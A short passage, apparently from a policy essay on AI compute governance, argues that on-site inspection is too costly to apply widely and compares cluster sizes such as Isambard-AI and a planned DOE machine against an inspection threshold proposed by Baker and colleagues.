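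Inspection is also too expensive to apply everywhere. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. A 512-GPU cluster would fall below that threshold, so a government could cap a testing cluster at that size and avoid foreign inspection. Isambard-AI, with 5,448 GPUs, would exceed the threshold if one project used most of it for months. DOE's largest planned machine would far exceed it, and a rival that could not inspect the machine would have little reason to trust a promise to use it only for science.
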